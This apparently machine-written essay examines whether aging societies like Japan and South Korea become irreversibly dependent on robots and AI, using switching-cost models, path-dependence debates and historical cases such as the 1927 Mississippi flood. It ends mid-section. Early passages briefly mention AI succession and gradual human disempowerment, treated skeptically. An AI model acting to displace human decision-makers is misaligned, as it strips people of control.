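# Irreversible dependence on machine labor in societies short of workers

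## What the claim says and what irreversible dependence would mean

Irreversible dependence on machine labor is a hypothesis about countries whose workforces are shrinking. Machine labor is work that robots or AI systems do in place of people. Japan, South Korea and China all face labor shortages as their populations age, and employers there have begun to use robots and AI systems for jobs they struggle to fill. According to the hypothesis, this dependence will continue even if the shortage ends, because a society that rebuilds itself around machines loses the ability to do without them, has less reason to raise its birth rate, and eventually gives up its place to AI.

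That is several claims at once, and they need different kinds of evidence. As a chain it has five links:

1. Workers become scarce.
2. Machines fill the gap.
3. Employers, schools and regulators rebuild facilities, training and rules around the machines.
4. People can no longer easily return to the work, and the pressure to raise births weakens.
5. AI ends up in humanity's place.

Any of these links can fail while the ones before it hold. A country short of workers can admit migrants, keep older people in their jobs or let some services close, in which case machines never fill the gap. Economists call the machine response induced automation, meaning the development or adoption of labor-saving technology because workers are scarce. Its strength is an empirical question. Machines can also arrive without much rebuilding, as when a delivery robot uses the same hospital corridor as the porter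 before it. Link 4 contains two claims, and one could be true without the other, since a country could lose its welders and still pay for a generous pronatal policy, meaning government measures to raise the birth rate. People could also rely on machines permanently while still owning and directing them. The last step is succession, in which AI systems take the place of humanity as the main inhabitants or decision-makers of the future. It needs a separate argument, usually gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them.

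If each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier links are true, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. The 80 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why even very good evidence of labor shortages and robot purchases leaves most of the question open.

### Re-entry, persistence and lock-in

Re-entry is the return of people to work that machines have taken over. The re-entry cost is the one-off spending on training, refitting and reorganizing needed before people can do the work again. It excludes the wages paid afterward, although people may mean both when they complain that going back is "too expensive".

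Persistence means that machines stay in use after the labor shortage ends, for whatever reason. Lock-in is persistence caused by the cost of going back, where employers would choose people if going back were free.

A coffee shop can illustrate the difference between persistence and lock-in. South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026) describes Lounge X, a company that runs eight 24-hour coffee shops in South Korea with a robot arm preparing the drinks and no staff on site. Its chief executive points to the falling number of baristas in their early twenties. If young baristas became plentiful again and the company still used the robot arm, persistence and lock-in would look the same from outside. It would be persistence if the company kept the arm because it was cheaper through the night. It would be lock-in if the company would rather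 have a barista, but the shop had no counter to stand behind, nobody left in the firm knew how to train one, and the refit would cost more than it could ever earn back.

(Lounge X itself seems a poor candidate for lock-in. Human employees still prepare the coffee in four more of its shops, so the company has kept the know-how.)

Nobody can establish lock-in just by counting the machines still in use after a labor shortage ends. That requires knowing whether employers would go back to human workers if switching cost nothing. Economists write this comparison as a switching-cost condition, but the choice can rarely be observed. A firm can also be locked in on its own, as when a warehouse operator has a building that only robots can use while a new competitor hires people next door. A whole country is locked in only if competitors face the same obstacle, such as having nobody to train new workers.

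### Three grades of irreversibility

People use "irreversible" for at least three situations. In the mildest, people could undo the change within months or a few years, but doing so would be expensive. Most large investments, such as a kitchen refit, are irreversible in this sense.

A change can also be impossible to undo within a generation. More money does not shorten the wait by much, either because the last people able to teach a trade have died or because the future workers have not been born. Changes in birth rates always take this long to affect the workforce. South Korean statisticians define working age as 15 to 64, so everyone who will be of working age in 2040, apart from migrants, was alive by the end of 2025. A pronatal policy that starts now therefore cannot add workers by 2040, the year Japan has set for its robot target. If machines weaken the pressure to raise births, the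 effect will be on the workforce of the 2040s and later.

The strictest grade is a change that no amount of money or time can undo, because there are no longer enough people with the knowledge and authority to reverse it. Succession requires this grade or something close to it. Milder grades do not add up to it, because a hundred changes that are expensive to reverse can still be reversed. They could lead to it if each delay in returning to human labor made the return more expensive, but that claim about how costs grow needs its own evidence.

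Dependence concerns what people would lose if something disappeared. Even its strictest grade would not amount to replacement, which concerns who makes the decisions and whether people are around to make them. A modern city, for example, cannot give up electricity. Water pumps, hospitals and payment systems stop without it, and the people who once ran the alternatives are long dead. Going back would take decades, if it were possible at all. Yet hardly anyone regards this dependence as a harm, and nobody thinks electricity has replaced humanity, because people still decide what to use it for.

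A defender of the chain can answer that AI systems, unlike an electric current, can make decisions. That seems right to the extent that people delegate decisions to them. But then the conclusion rests on what AI systems do and how much people delegate, and dependence by itself does little to support it.

### The shrinking workforce

South Korea has the starkest projections. In the central scenario from Statistics Korea, the national statistics agency, the population would fall by about 30 percent, from 51.8 million now to 36.2 million by 2072. The working-age population would fall by about 55 percent, from 36.74 million in 2022 (Daum, *Population forecast to drop below 50 million by 2033*) to 16.58 million in 2072 (The Korea Daily, *Korea’s population set to plummet back to 1970s levels*). The number of children and old people per 100 people of working age would rise from 40.6 to 118.5.

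These figures depend on the agency's assumption that the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, climbs back above 1.0 after 2036. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable without migration. In its previous projection, two years earlier, the agency expected a decline 1.27 million smaller. *Half of Koreans could be over 65 by 2072* (Choi, 2023) reports that the agency's worst case ends at 30.1 million people. Scarcity of workers is still the best supported link in the chain, at least for the next fifteen years, because the people who will be of working age are already alive.

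### Robot targets and robots in use

Press reports often describe Japan's plan as 10 million AI robots by 2040. The number comes from *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), an overview of the national AI robotics strategy by ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議, a liaison conference of several ministries. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has presented the figure to reporters, as in The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The ministries want to deploy robots on that scale across 18 fields, including logistics, construction, nursing care, farming, policing and defense. The 10 million figure appears to be recent, since the goals in the March version, 内閣官房's *AIロボティクス戦略*, include no number of robots.

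ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議's *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), the sector-by-sector roadmap, gives more detailed targets. For factories that make many products in small lots, the ministries plan for 160,000 robots in 2030 and 2.21 million in 2040, roughly a fourteenfold increase. For logistics, they plan for 80,000 and 1.6 million in the same years, roughly a twentyfold increase. According to a note in the roadmap, these estimates assume full use of the necessary policy resources.

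In 2025, 5 million industrial robots were operating in the world's factories, half the number Japan alone wants by 2040. This is the latest yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, as summarized in InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). The table adds Chinese figures from IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) and IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026), Japanese and South Korean stocks from TechNode's *China installed nearly 300000 industrial robots in 2024* (2025), and robot densities from IFR (2026).

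| | Industrial robots in use, 2024 | New in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,027,000 | 354,000 | 166 |
| Japan | 450,000 | 36,219 | 446 |
| South Korea | 392,000 | 30,000 | 1,220 |

At the 2025 pace, Japan would add about 540,000 industrial robots in fifteen years. This figure is not fully comparable with the Japanese target, which also covers machines that patrol car parks or clean shops, because the IFR counts only factory robots. Even so, the target is a statement of intent and very weak evidence that machines have filled the labor gap.

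Recent figures for factory robot installations do not fit the second link especially well either. Japan's new installations fell by 19 percent in 2025, and South Korea's have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019, although both countries were aging throughout. Car makers' investment cycles probably explain part of this, and factory robots are only one kind of machine labor, but a shortage of workers clearly does not automatically lead to robot orders.

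China accounted for 59 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029 and cites a labor shortage due to demographic change. The federation represents companies that sell robots, so its account of why customers buy them deserves some caution. In the same release, its president gives a different cause for China's success, a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago.

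Japan's motives are mixed as well. The ministries cite structural labor shortages, but they also want more than 30 percent of the world market and ¥20 trillion of an expected ¥60 trillion in sales in 2040. They describe a loop in which robots at work produce data, the data improve the AI models, and better, cheaper robots then sell more widely. If the loop works, robots may persist after the shortage without lock-in, either because they have become the better choice or because the government wants to protect an important industry.

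Most of the rebuilding of workplaces for robots is still only planned. ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議 notes in the roadmap that a factory has to change its layout and processes to suit automation, and that small manufacturers often find the conversion too expensive to pay off. The ministries are also reviewing the rules on fences around industrial robots, on the fire risk when many robots charge unattended, and on fire walls that block automated vehicles in warehouses. The Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ* adds safety certification and steady public purchasing, and aims to make it ordinary for people and AI robots to share a workplace. A shared workplace still has room for people, and a fire shutter that lets a robot cart through does not keep a worker out, so most of these changes would raise the re-entry cost little, if at all, and training is more likely to be the problem.

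In late 2026, robots' ability to do physical work without people is still fairly modest. According to the ministries' assessment, revised in May 2026, AI-controlled robots handle only simple tasks and have problems with accuracy and speed, while conventional programmed robots are fast and accurate but need elaborate preparation for anything complicated. Wheeled robots are common on flat factory floors. In messier surroundings, mobile robots still need laborious set-up and intermittent help from workers, and the ministries do not expect AI robots to take on delicate finger work before about 2030. On 2 July 2026, The Star likewise called the real-life use and performance of AI robots limited. At the end of September, Udinmwen (2026), in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*, showed a wheeled humanoid carrying dishes in a trial at a Nagoya hospital. South Korea had about 9,000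 unstaffed shops by the end of 2024, according to its fire agency, but many of these rely on self-service, so customers do part of the work. This evidence does not cover AI systems that do desk work, where grip and balance do not matter. Robots also need people to work on them. Japan's economy ministry expects more than 3.3 million unfilled jobs requiring AI and robotics skills in 2040, according to MLex's *Japan estimates over 3.3m unfilled jobs requiring AI, robotics skills in 2040*.

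## Economic models of when a switch to machines is not undone

A shortage of workers makes people more expensive to employ, and when the shortage ends they become cheaper again. For a single firm, a simple calculation can show whether the employer would then give up its machines, and can distinguish lock-in from other reasons to keep them. Uncertainty, the choices of other firms and the work of inventors complicate the answer.

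### The switching rule

Suppose people and machines can do a job equally well. Let w be the yearly cost of having people do it and m the yearly cost of running the machines, including electricity, repairs and technicians. Automating costs a one-off sum I, the re-entry cost is R, and the interest rate is r. The firm expects this year's costs to continue forever and cannot resell used machines.

A firm pays w a year for workers or m a year to run machines, and it pays a one-time cost of I to install machines or R to return to workers. At interest rate r, paying w every year forever is equivalent to paying w/r today, because a deposit of w/r earns w a year in interest. A firm that employs people therefore automates when w/r is greater than I + m/r, which means when w is above m + rI. A firm that already has machines returns to people when m/r is greater than R + w/r, which means when w is below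 m − rR. Between the two thresholds, the firm keeps its current method.

In an invented example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, machines cost 80 a year to run (m), switching to them costs 200 (I), switching back to people costs 300 (R), and the interest rate is 5 percent (r). The firm automates when the annual cost of people (w) rises above m + rI = 80 + 10 = 90, and switches back when it falls below m − rR = 80 − 15 = 65. Before the shortage w is 85, so the firm employs people. The shortage raises w to 95, and the firm automates. When the shortage ends, w returns to 85, but the firm keeps the machines because w is still above 65. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has gone.

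At w = 85, the firm is not locked in, because it would keep its machines even if going back to workers were free. It has already paid for the machines, and running them costs only 80. The re-entry cost changes the firm's decision only if w falls to between 65 and 80.

The firm in this example also mistook a temporary shortage for a permanent one. If it had known the shortage would end, it would have expected to save 15 a year during the shortage and 5 a year afterward. At 5 percent interest, those savings repay the 200 only if the shortage lasts more than about 14 years. So on these terms, a short shortage should not cause a switch if everyone expects it to be short. The shortages in Japan and South Korea will probably last much longer than 14 years, and foresight would not stop employers there from automating.

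### When the machines wear out

When its machines wear out, the firm must pay either for new ones or for re-entry. If the replacement is treated as permanent for simplicity, the firm compares the total cost of machines, I + m/r, with the total cost of workers, R + w/r, and returns to workers when w is below m + r(I − R). The table applies the two return rules to a firm whose shortage has ended, with w back at 85.

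| Machines | m | R | People return when w is below | What the firm does at w = 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still working | 80 | 300 | 65 | Keeps its machines |
| Still working | 80 | 0 | 80 | Keeps its machines |
| Worn out | 80 | 300 | 75 | Buys new machines |
| Worn out | 80 | 0 | 90 | Goes back to people |
| Worn out | 60 | 0 | 70 | Buys new machines |

The third and fourth rows together show lock-in. The firm would choose people if going back were free, but because it costs 300, the firm buys machines again. Worn-out equipment cannot sustain lock-in, since the money spent on the first machine does not affect whether the firm should buy a second. Lock-in can persist through lost skills and altered institutions, because a closed training course does not reopen when a machine breaks, and a licensing rule written for machines stays in force until somebody changes it.

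At w = 85, people cost 5 a year less than new machines, which cost 80 to run plus 10 in interest on the purchase price. A saving of 5 a year forever is worth 100 today, so any re-entry cost above 100 keeps the machines in place. A government could break the lock-in in this example with a one-off grant of slightly more than 200, so it is irreversible only in the mildest sense.

Assuming that machines never wear out understates their cost. If they last ten years and the firm keeps buying new ones, the purchase price works out at about 26 a year instead of 10. The firm then automates above about 106 and, when a machine wears out, returns to workers below about 91. Both thresholds are higher, but the gap between them is still 15, the yearly interest on the re-entry cost.

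The makeup of the re-entry cost also matters, because a new competitor does not have to pay all of it. Suppose 220 of the 300 is for refitting a building designed around robots and 80 is for training. A newcomer that needs premises anyway, and can build for people as cheaply as for machines, pays only the 80. Its workers cost 85 + 4 = 89 a year, against 90 for machines, so it hires people and undercuts the older firm. If refitting cost 80 and training 220, the newcomer's workers would cost 85 + 11 = 96 a year. It would then buy machines too, and the whole industry would be locked in.

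In the last row of the table, machines have become cheaper to run, and the firm keeps using them without being locked in, since going back would cost nothing. This may be the most likely way for machines to outlast a labor shortage, given how much governments and companies are spending to improve them. The data loop that Japan's ministries hope for would work by lowering m in this way.

### How uncertainty widens the gap

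Real firms expect their costs to change. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modeled a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product follows a random walk, so past movements do not help predict the next one. An idle firm has the option to enter, and an active firm has the option to leave. Using either option exchanges it for the other, so the firm waits until acting is more than barely profitable. It enters only at a price above its running cost plus interest on the entry cost, and leaves only at a price below its running cost minus interest on the exit cost.

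Those two sums correspond to the thresholds of 90 and 65 in the example above, and uncertainty widens the gap between them. Suppose people cost 95 now, and next year their cost will settle permanently at either 115 or 75, with equal chances. The average is still 95, so under the simple rule the firm should automate at once, at a total cost of 1,800 in today's money. If it waits, it pays 95 for the year and then buys machines only if the cost of people has risen, which brings the expected total to about 1,662. Waiting is cheaper because the firm avoids buying machines if people become cheaper. With swings of 20 in either direction, the firm should automate immediately only if people cost more than about 108. The same reasoning lowers the threshold for going back to people from 65 to about 47.

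Dixit found considerable hysteresis in his numerical solutions even when sunk costs (costs a firm cannot recover) were small. Firms also seem to behave this way. According to Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), they don't invest until the price is well above long-run average cost, and they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses.

Uncertainty gives the irreversibility hypothesis only limited support, because it makes employers slower to automate as well as slower to return to people. If they never automate, there is no switch to undo. Which effect matters more depends on what is uncertain. The number of future workers is unusually easy to predict, so employers in an aging country have little reason to wait and see whether the shortage is real. The price of next year's robots is much harder to predict, and an employer who expects it to fall has a good reason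 to put off buying.

### When the cost of going back depends on other firms

The re-entry cost R has so far been fixed, but in practice it depends on how many other firms employ people for the same job. Rehiring welders is fairly cheap in a town with a welding school and several other employers of welders, and very expensive for a firm that is the only one looking. Suppose R is 300 when no other firm employs people for the job and 50 once most firms do. With R = 50, a firm whose machines have worn out goes back to people when they cost less than 87.5. At w = 85 it therefore hires people if R = 50, but buys new machines if R = 300. The same wages, machine prices and interest rate now allow two stable outcomes, or equilibria, one in which every firm uses machines and one in which every firm employs people. Economists use the term increasing returns when a choice becomes more attractive as more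 others make it.

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard, described in David's (1985) *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged the keys by trial and error so that the metal typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 machines with his layout, and rival designs that could not jam were already appearing. The middle row of one competing keyboard held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s manufacturers were converging on QWERTY.

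David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which people learned on QWERTY from the start. Offices gained more from typewriters that matched what typists knew, and typists gained more from learning the layout that offices owned. Each new typist who learned QWERTY made it slightly more likely that the next one would. David compares the process to repeatedly drawing a ball at random from an urn of colored balls and putting it back with another of the same color, which raises the chance of drawing that color again. In the version he relies on, where the leading color's advantage grows without limit, one color's share is certain to approach 100 percent, but nobody can know beforehand which color it will be. Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, calls this property non-ergodicity, meaning that small events early on do not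 always average out.

David's distinction between hardware and skills is the part of his account most relevant to machine labor. Makers of other typewriters could switch to QWERTY cheaply, but typists could not easily switch to another layout, so the industry adapted the machines to the people. If the same holds for robots, training will make up more of the cost of returning to human labor than equipment will. David also points out that firms did not retrain typists themselves because an employer would lose the money as soon as a typist took her new skill elsewhere. The wartime US Navy, rather than a private firm, tried retraining typists on a different layout. A firm that paid to revive a lost trade would run the same risk, so each employer would prefer that another one pay, even if bringing the trade back were worth it for the industry as a whole.

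*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed with a formal model that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse this. In the welding town, for example, a grant to one firm brings back that firm's welders but leaves the re-entry cost at 300 for every other firm. To have a lasting effect, the government would have to support enough firms at the same time, although it could stop once most of them employed people again.

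Arthur's emphasis on chance fits machine labor rather badly, because employers who automate are responding to a nationwide shortage of workers, which is neither small nor random. His model still applies in one respect, which is that a choice reinforces itself once many have made it.

### Is lock-in a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis object to the inference that because history matters, markets get stuck with bad choices. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, their term for any case in which earlier choices shape later ones. In the first degree, a choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people failed to choose a better alternative that was known and feasible. They accept that the first two are common, but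 argue that hardly anyone has shown a convincing case of the third.

Liebowitz and Margolis do not count a failure to switch as an error if arranging the switch would cost more than it would bring. This applies to the firm with worn-out machines, which would spend 300 to go back to people and gain 100. The firm may regret having automated, but given its current position, buying new machines is the right decision.

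Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute an example of Arthur's in which people choose between two technologies. The first person to choose gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B improves faster as more people use it. Arthur concludes that everyone will choose A, even if so many people eventually join that B would have been better. Liebowitz and Margolis first consider the case in which everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users. B is then better with more than thirty users. If people know this and expect enough others to join, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, choosing A is unlucky but unavoidable. Avoidable lock-in requires that someone knows B is better and still fails to profit from knowing it. The owner of B could pay early users to join and earn the money back later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 expected users,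 the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments, compared with 1,450 for the owner of A.

Liebowitz and Margolis's historical example is the contest between the Betamax and VHS formats for home video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for about two years. RCA then began to sell VHS machines that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was selling better. Betamax's early lead did not protect it from a format that buyers preferred. Liebowitz and Margolis also consider the evidence against QWERTY highly problematic. This matters for David's conclusion that the industry standardized on the "wrong system", which depends on which keyboard is faster, though his remark about skills does not.

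This seems to weaken the claim that dependence on machines is a trap more than the claim that it is irreversible. The hypothesis of irreversible dependence requires only that a country find it too expensive to go back, which can happen even if every employer made sensible decisions. But anyone who calls this outcome a failure has to name a better alternative that people could actually have chosen.

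The remedy of ownership is also weaker for human skills than for video formats. Sony could own Betamax, but nobody can own the trade of welding and collect a share of what future welders earn. Liebowitz and Margolis list two other reasons that economists have given for bad paths: people who cannot coordinate, and affected people who are not yet born. They doubt that these reasons establish a market failure in general. Both are plausible here, though, since the people who might want a trade back in 2060 have no say in whether its training courses close now. (David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that path dependence has subtler policy implications than his critics had presumed.)

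### How a shortage changes what inventors work on

In the last row of the table, m fell from 80 to 60 without explanation. A shortage of workers could cause such a fall by changing what inventors work on. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that act on inventors. A price effect draws them toward scarce inputs, because the products of those inputs are expensive, while a market size effect draws them toward abundant inputs, because an invention then has more users. The strength of these forces depends on how easily inputs such as labor and machines can replace each other. When the number of human welders shrinks, a better hand tool is worth more per welder but sells to fewer of them, while the market for welding robots grows.

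Scarce labor can speed up or slow technological progress, depending on the technology. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, calls a technology strongly labor saving if improving it reduces the marginal product of labor, the output that one more worker adds, and strongly labor complementary if improving it raises that output. Scarcity encourages advances in the first kind and discourages them in the second, partly because fewer workers are available to use the invention. Most standard growth models assume that technology raises the marginal product of labor, so a labor shortage slows progress in them. Technology tends to be labor saving in models where machines take over tasks from workers, and these models are the closest to machine labor.

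Whichever case applies, Acemoglu finds that labor scarcity changes technology in a way that makes an extra worker worth less than under the technology that would otherwise have been used. If this continued for decades, the tools for human work would fall behind machines.

More labor, however, shifts technology back toward using labor. In Acemoglu's basic model, the technology in use depends on the present supply of workers and other inputs, so if the workers came back and there was only one best technology for that supply, the old technology would come back too. For the switch to machines to last, one has to add the assumption that people do not forget a good robot design when wages fall. That seems obviously true, but remembered designs make machines cheaper, so their use persists without lock-in.

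Acemoglu's model also implies that if each firm in a competitive market picks the best technology for itself, a small change in technology caused by a labor shortage cannot be an advance, because firms were already using whatever gave the highest output after costs. An advance requires something more, such as one firm's experience helping others or a supplier developing a machine for many customers. Japan's data loop would meet this requirement if the companies share what their robots learn.

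Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested a model of this type against data and found more automation innovation in countries that were aging faster. As their model predicts, automation responded more strongly to aging in industries that rely on middle-aged workers and in those with more opportunities to automate. These results are good evidence that a shortage of workers leads to automation, but little evidence of whether employers would switch back if young workers became plentiful again, because that can't be observed in a country that is aging.

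### Whether the old method comes back

All these models can be tested by comparing places that have the same wages and the same access to machines. If there are several equilibria, two such places can go on working differently because one of them once had a labor shortage. But if there is only one equilibrium, current costs alone determine how people do the work, so the old method should come back when labor does.

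An observer applying the test has to wait until the machines wear out, because a firm may keep using working machines for years only because it has already paid for them. The observer also has to check machine prices. If robots became much cheaper during the shortage, firms would not return to the old method even with a single equilibrium, because costs would not have returned to their earlier level.

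A comparison with a similar place that never ran short of workers can help with the second problem. If employers there also bought the machines, then the machines had become the better choice. If they kept employing people, the shortage itself probably had a lasting effect. The 1927 Mississippi flood allows such a comparison because it drove farm workers out of some counties and spared others. A lasting difference would still not quite prove lock-in, because the place with the shortage may have become especially good at running machines, in which case its firms would keep them even if switching back to workers cost nothing. Ruling this out requires knowing what firms actually pay when they switch back.

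Acemoglu mentions that hemp spinners in fourteenth-century China used a sophisticated spinning wheel, which later generations abandoned and did not adopt for cotton. The historian Mark Elvin suggested that cheap and abundant labor had made it unprofitable. If he is right, the case is consistent with a single equilibrium. But spinning by simpler means was probably a common skill throughout, so the re-entry cost would have been close to zero, and the case is weak evidence about work that nobody remembers how to do. The model also assumes that a firm can pay R at any time, whereas training an expert can take many years however much the firm spends.

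## Historical evidence on labor shortages and mechanization

The ideal test of whether machines outlast a labor shortage would follow one place as workers leave, employers mechanize and workers become plentiful again. The best-documented historical cases cover only parts of that sequence. Large numbers of workers left American farms within a few years of the Mississippi flood of 1927, and another large group left when the government ended a program for Mexican farm workers in 1964. Other research covers regions where many workers suddenly arrived.

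### The Mississippi flood of 1927

Before the flood, cotton planters in the Mississippi Delta relied on Black sharecroppers and laborers, whom they paid little and tried hard to keep. Southern laws made it illegal to hire another planter's workers, or to be unemployed and without housing. Planters also offered their workers some protection from white violence, which gave them a reason to stay. Tractors could already cut the labor needed for planting and cultivation by about 30 percent, but southern planters hardly used them. They still needed many people to pick the crop by hand, and because they hired those people by the year, using a tractor in spring probably saved them little money.

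In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Red Cross camps took in 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. In practice local white planters controlled the camps, and guards forced people to work and beat some who tried to leave. After that, planters had little credibility as protectors. The *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, described the abuse and listed jobs in northern cities, and many families moved away. In November 1927 an engineering journal reported that most families had left some Delta districts where nobody could raise a crop that year, and that farm-machinery salesmen had been busy there.

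Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated the flood as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions in some places but spares similar ones nearby. They followed 163 cotton-growing counties in four states from 1900 to 1970. For each census year, they estimated how far a completely flooded county had diverged from an unflooded one in the same state since before the flood. The method assumes that flooded and unflooded counties would have changed in the same way without the flood. Consistent with this, their Black population shares had moved together before the 1920s.

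Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to other counties. That would take a county with the average share of 46 percent down to about 40 percent. The estimates in the table are converted to percentages and also adjust for each county's earlier values.

| Flooded counties relative to unflooded ones | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
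| Black share of the population | −12% | −15% | −10%* |
| Black population | −13% | −7%* | −26% |
| Total population | −2%* | +4%* | −4%* |
| Value of farm equipment | +8%* | +81% | +202% |
| Average farm size | −1%* | +3%* | +79% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Hornbeck and Naidu conclude that the fall in the Black share lasted until 1970. Their simplest comparison supports this, but the 1970 figure in their stricter comparison could be due to chance. The evidence for 1970 is stronger for a fall in the number of Black residents.

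Planters took some time to change how they farmed. By 1930 they had roughly replaced the equipment that the flood destroyed, and by 1940 they owned 81 percent more equipment than planters in unflooded counties, relative to the difference in 1925. Adjusting further for location, soil and terrain lowers the figure to 46 percent. They also bought more mules and horses at first, and the number of these animals fell only in the 1950s. Tractors were still so rare in 1940 that the flood had added only about four per hundred farms. Much of the later growth came when mechanical cotton pickers reached the market after the Second World War, and planters in the flooded counties bought more of the new equipment than their neighbors in other counties did.

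Several checks support the link between the departure of workers and mechanization. Before 1927, counties near other large southern rivers resembled the flooded ones, with more Black residents and smaller farms than counties farther away. Hornbeck and Naidu compared 171 of these riverside counties with 72 farther from the water and found no similar change after 1927. If anything, the riverside counties invested somewhat less in equipment. The gap between flooded and unflooded counties also kept growing for decades. If planters had only been replacing lost equipment with newer models, the unflooded counties would have caught up as their own equipment wore out.

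The total population hardly changed, because white workers moved in as Black workers left. Planters therefore ran short of a particular kind of very cheap labor rather than of people. Japan and South Korea will have fewer working-age people overall, so their employers may have a stronger incentive to mechanize than the planters did.

### Why the flood suggests a single equilibrium

Hornbeck and Naidu model a planter who can pay Black workers less than they would earn elsewhere, because a worker who leaves loses the planter's protection and has to pay to move. In an invented example, a worker could earn 100 a year in the North, values the protection at 10, and faces moving costs equivalent to 15 a year, so he will stay for 75. After the abuse in the camps, he values the protection at only 3, and his moving costs fall to 5 because the flood has already driven him from his home. The planter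 now has to pay him 92. If moving costs later return to 15 but the worker's trust does not recover, the planter still has to pay 82.

In terms of the switching rule, the flood raised w, the yearly cost of employing people, and part of the increase was permanent. Cheap labor was still scarce after the water receded, so the extra machinery of 1940 and 1970 is not evidence of hysteresis.

The case for lock-in would be stronger if each planter's investment had made machines more profitable for the neighbors, for example by letting them share mechanics and experience. The Delta could then have had two equilibria, and planters might have been stuck with labor-intensive farming until the flood pushed enough of them to mechanize at once. In that case, planters should have ended up richer, and land prices should have jumped as soon as buyers understood what was happening.

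The price of farmland changed little right after the flood, and Hornbeck and Naidu can rule out a large immediate increase. Planters also acted as if they expected the loss of workers to hurt them. They applied to the Red Cross to have their workers sent back, and the Delta and Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations, moved its workers by special train to its own camp. The company's profits did not rise afterward. Hornbeck and Naidu therefore read the evidence as consistent with a single equilibrium, in which landowners adapt to whatever labor is available.

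This counts against a strong version of lock-in, in which mechanized planters would have kept their machines no matter how many workers came back. If there is only one equilibrium, planters should return to the old method when labor becomes cheap again. The flood also provides no evidence that mechanization sustained itself once enough neighbors had mechanized.

But the inference has two weaknesses. Land prices can reflect a gain that planters share by mechanizing together, as in Arthur's models of increasing returns, but they are little guide to what it would cost an individual planter to go back. That cost could be high even if land prices had never jumped. Hornbeck and Naidu also leave such adjustment costs out of their model.

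The workers also never returned. Using individual records that other researchers had matched between the 1920 and 1930 censuses, Hornbeck and Naidu found that Black residents of flooded counties were 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county. Black people from elsewhere were no more likely to move into flooded counties than into others. Planters could in principle have gone back to hand labor, but because cheap labor did not become plentiful again, nobody observed whether they would have done so when their tractors wore out.

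### Why cotton workers stayed away

Cause and effect are harder to separate after 1940, when farmers across the South bought mechanical pickers while millions of people left the cotton fields. Historians have long disagreed about which came first. The economists Peterson and Kislev attributed 79 percent of the fall in hand-picking to better wages in manufacturing and only 21 percent to machines.

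Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, re-estimated the causes for 12 cotton states between 1949 and 1964 and reached the opposite conclusion. They note that real pay for picking cotton fell by 31 percent over this period, which is hard to reconcile with a growing shortage of pickers. They estimate that mechanization and government programs that took land out of cotton played the largest roles. If they are right, the first two links of the chain happened partly in reverse order in the 1950s, with machines and farm policy removing the demand for workers before the workers left.

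Some growers owned machines without depending on them. In 1950, between 75 and 100 growers in South Carolina bought mechanical pickers in case they ran short of labor, but continued to have their crop picked by hand. A survey that counted these machines as machine labor would have overstated how much the growers relied on it.

Workers who left for better jobs rarely came back for decades, according to Grove and Heinicke, because they had settled permanently in cities. The Soil Bank, a federal program that paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton, reduced cotton acreage in only four years. At its peak in 1958, farmers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton. Grove and Heinicke suggest that even this temporary fall in demand for labor may have cost laborers so much income that they moved away for good.

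That would be genuine hysteresis, but caused by workers' other jobs rather than by machines. To bring back a former cotton picker who now works in a Chicago factory, a farm has to offer more than the factory pays. In the switching rule, this raises the ongoing wage, w, rather than the one-time cost of re-entry. A country that wanted workers back in its care homes or warehouses could face the same problem even if every building were still suitable for them.

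### The end of the bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico allowed American employers to hire Mexican laborers, or braceros, for a season at a time. In its later years the program brought almost half a million workers a year to American farms. The Kennedy administration made braceros much more expensive in March 1962 by raising the wage farmers had to pay them, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. The main aim was to improve wages and employment for American farm workers. The result seemed certain to many people, including a sociologist who told Congress in 1961 that extending the program was like "repealing the law of gravity".

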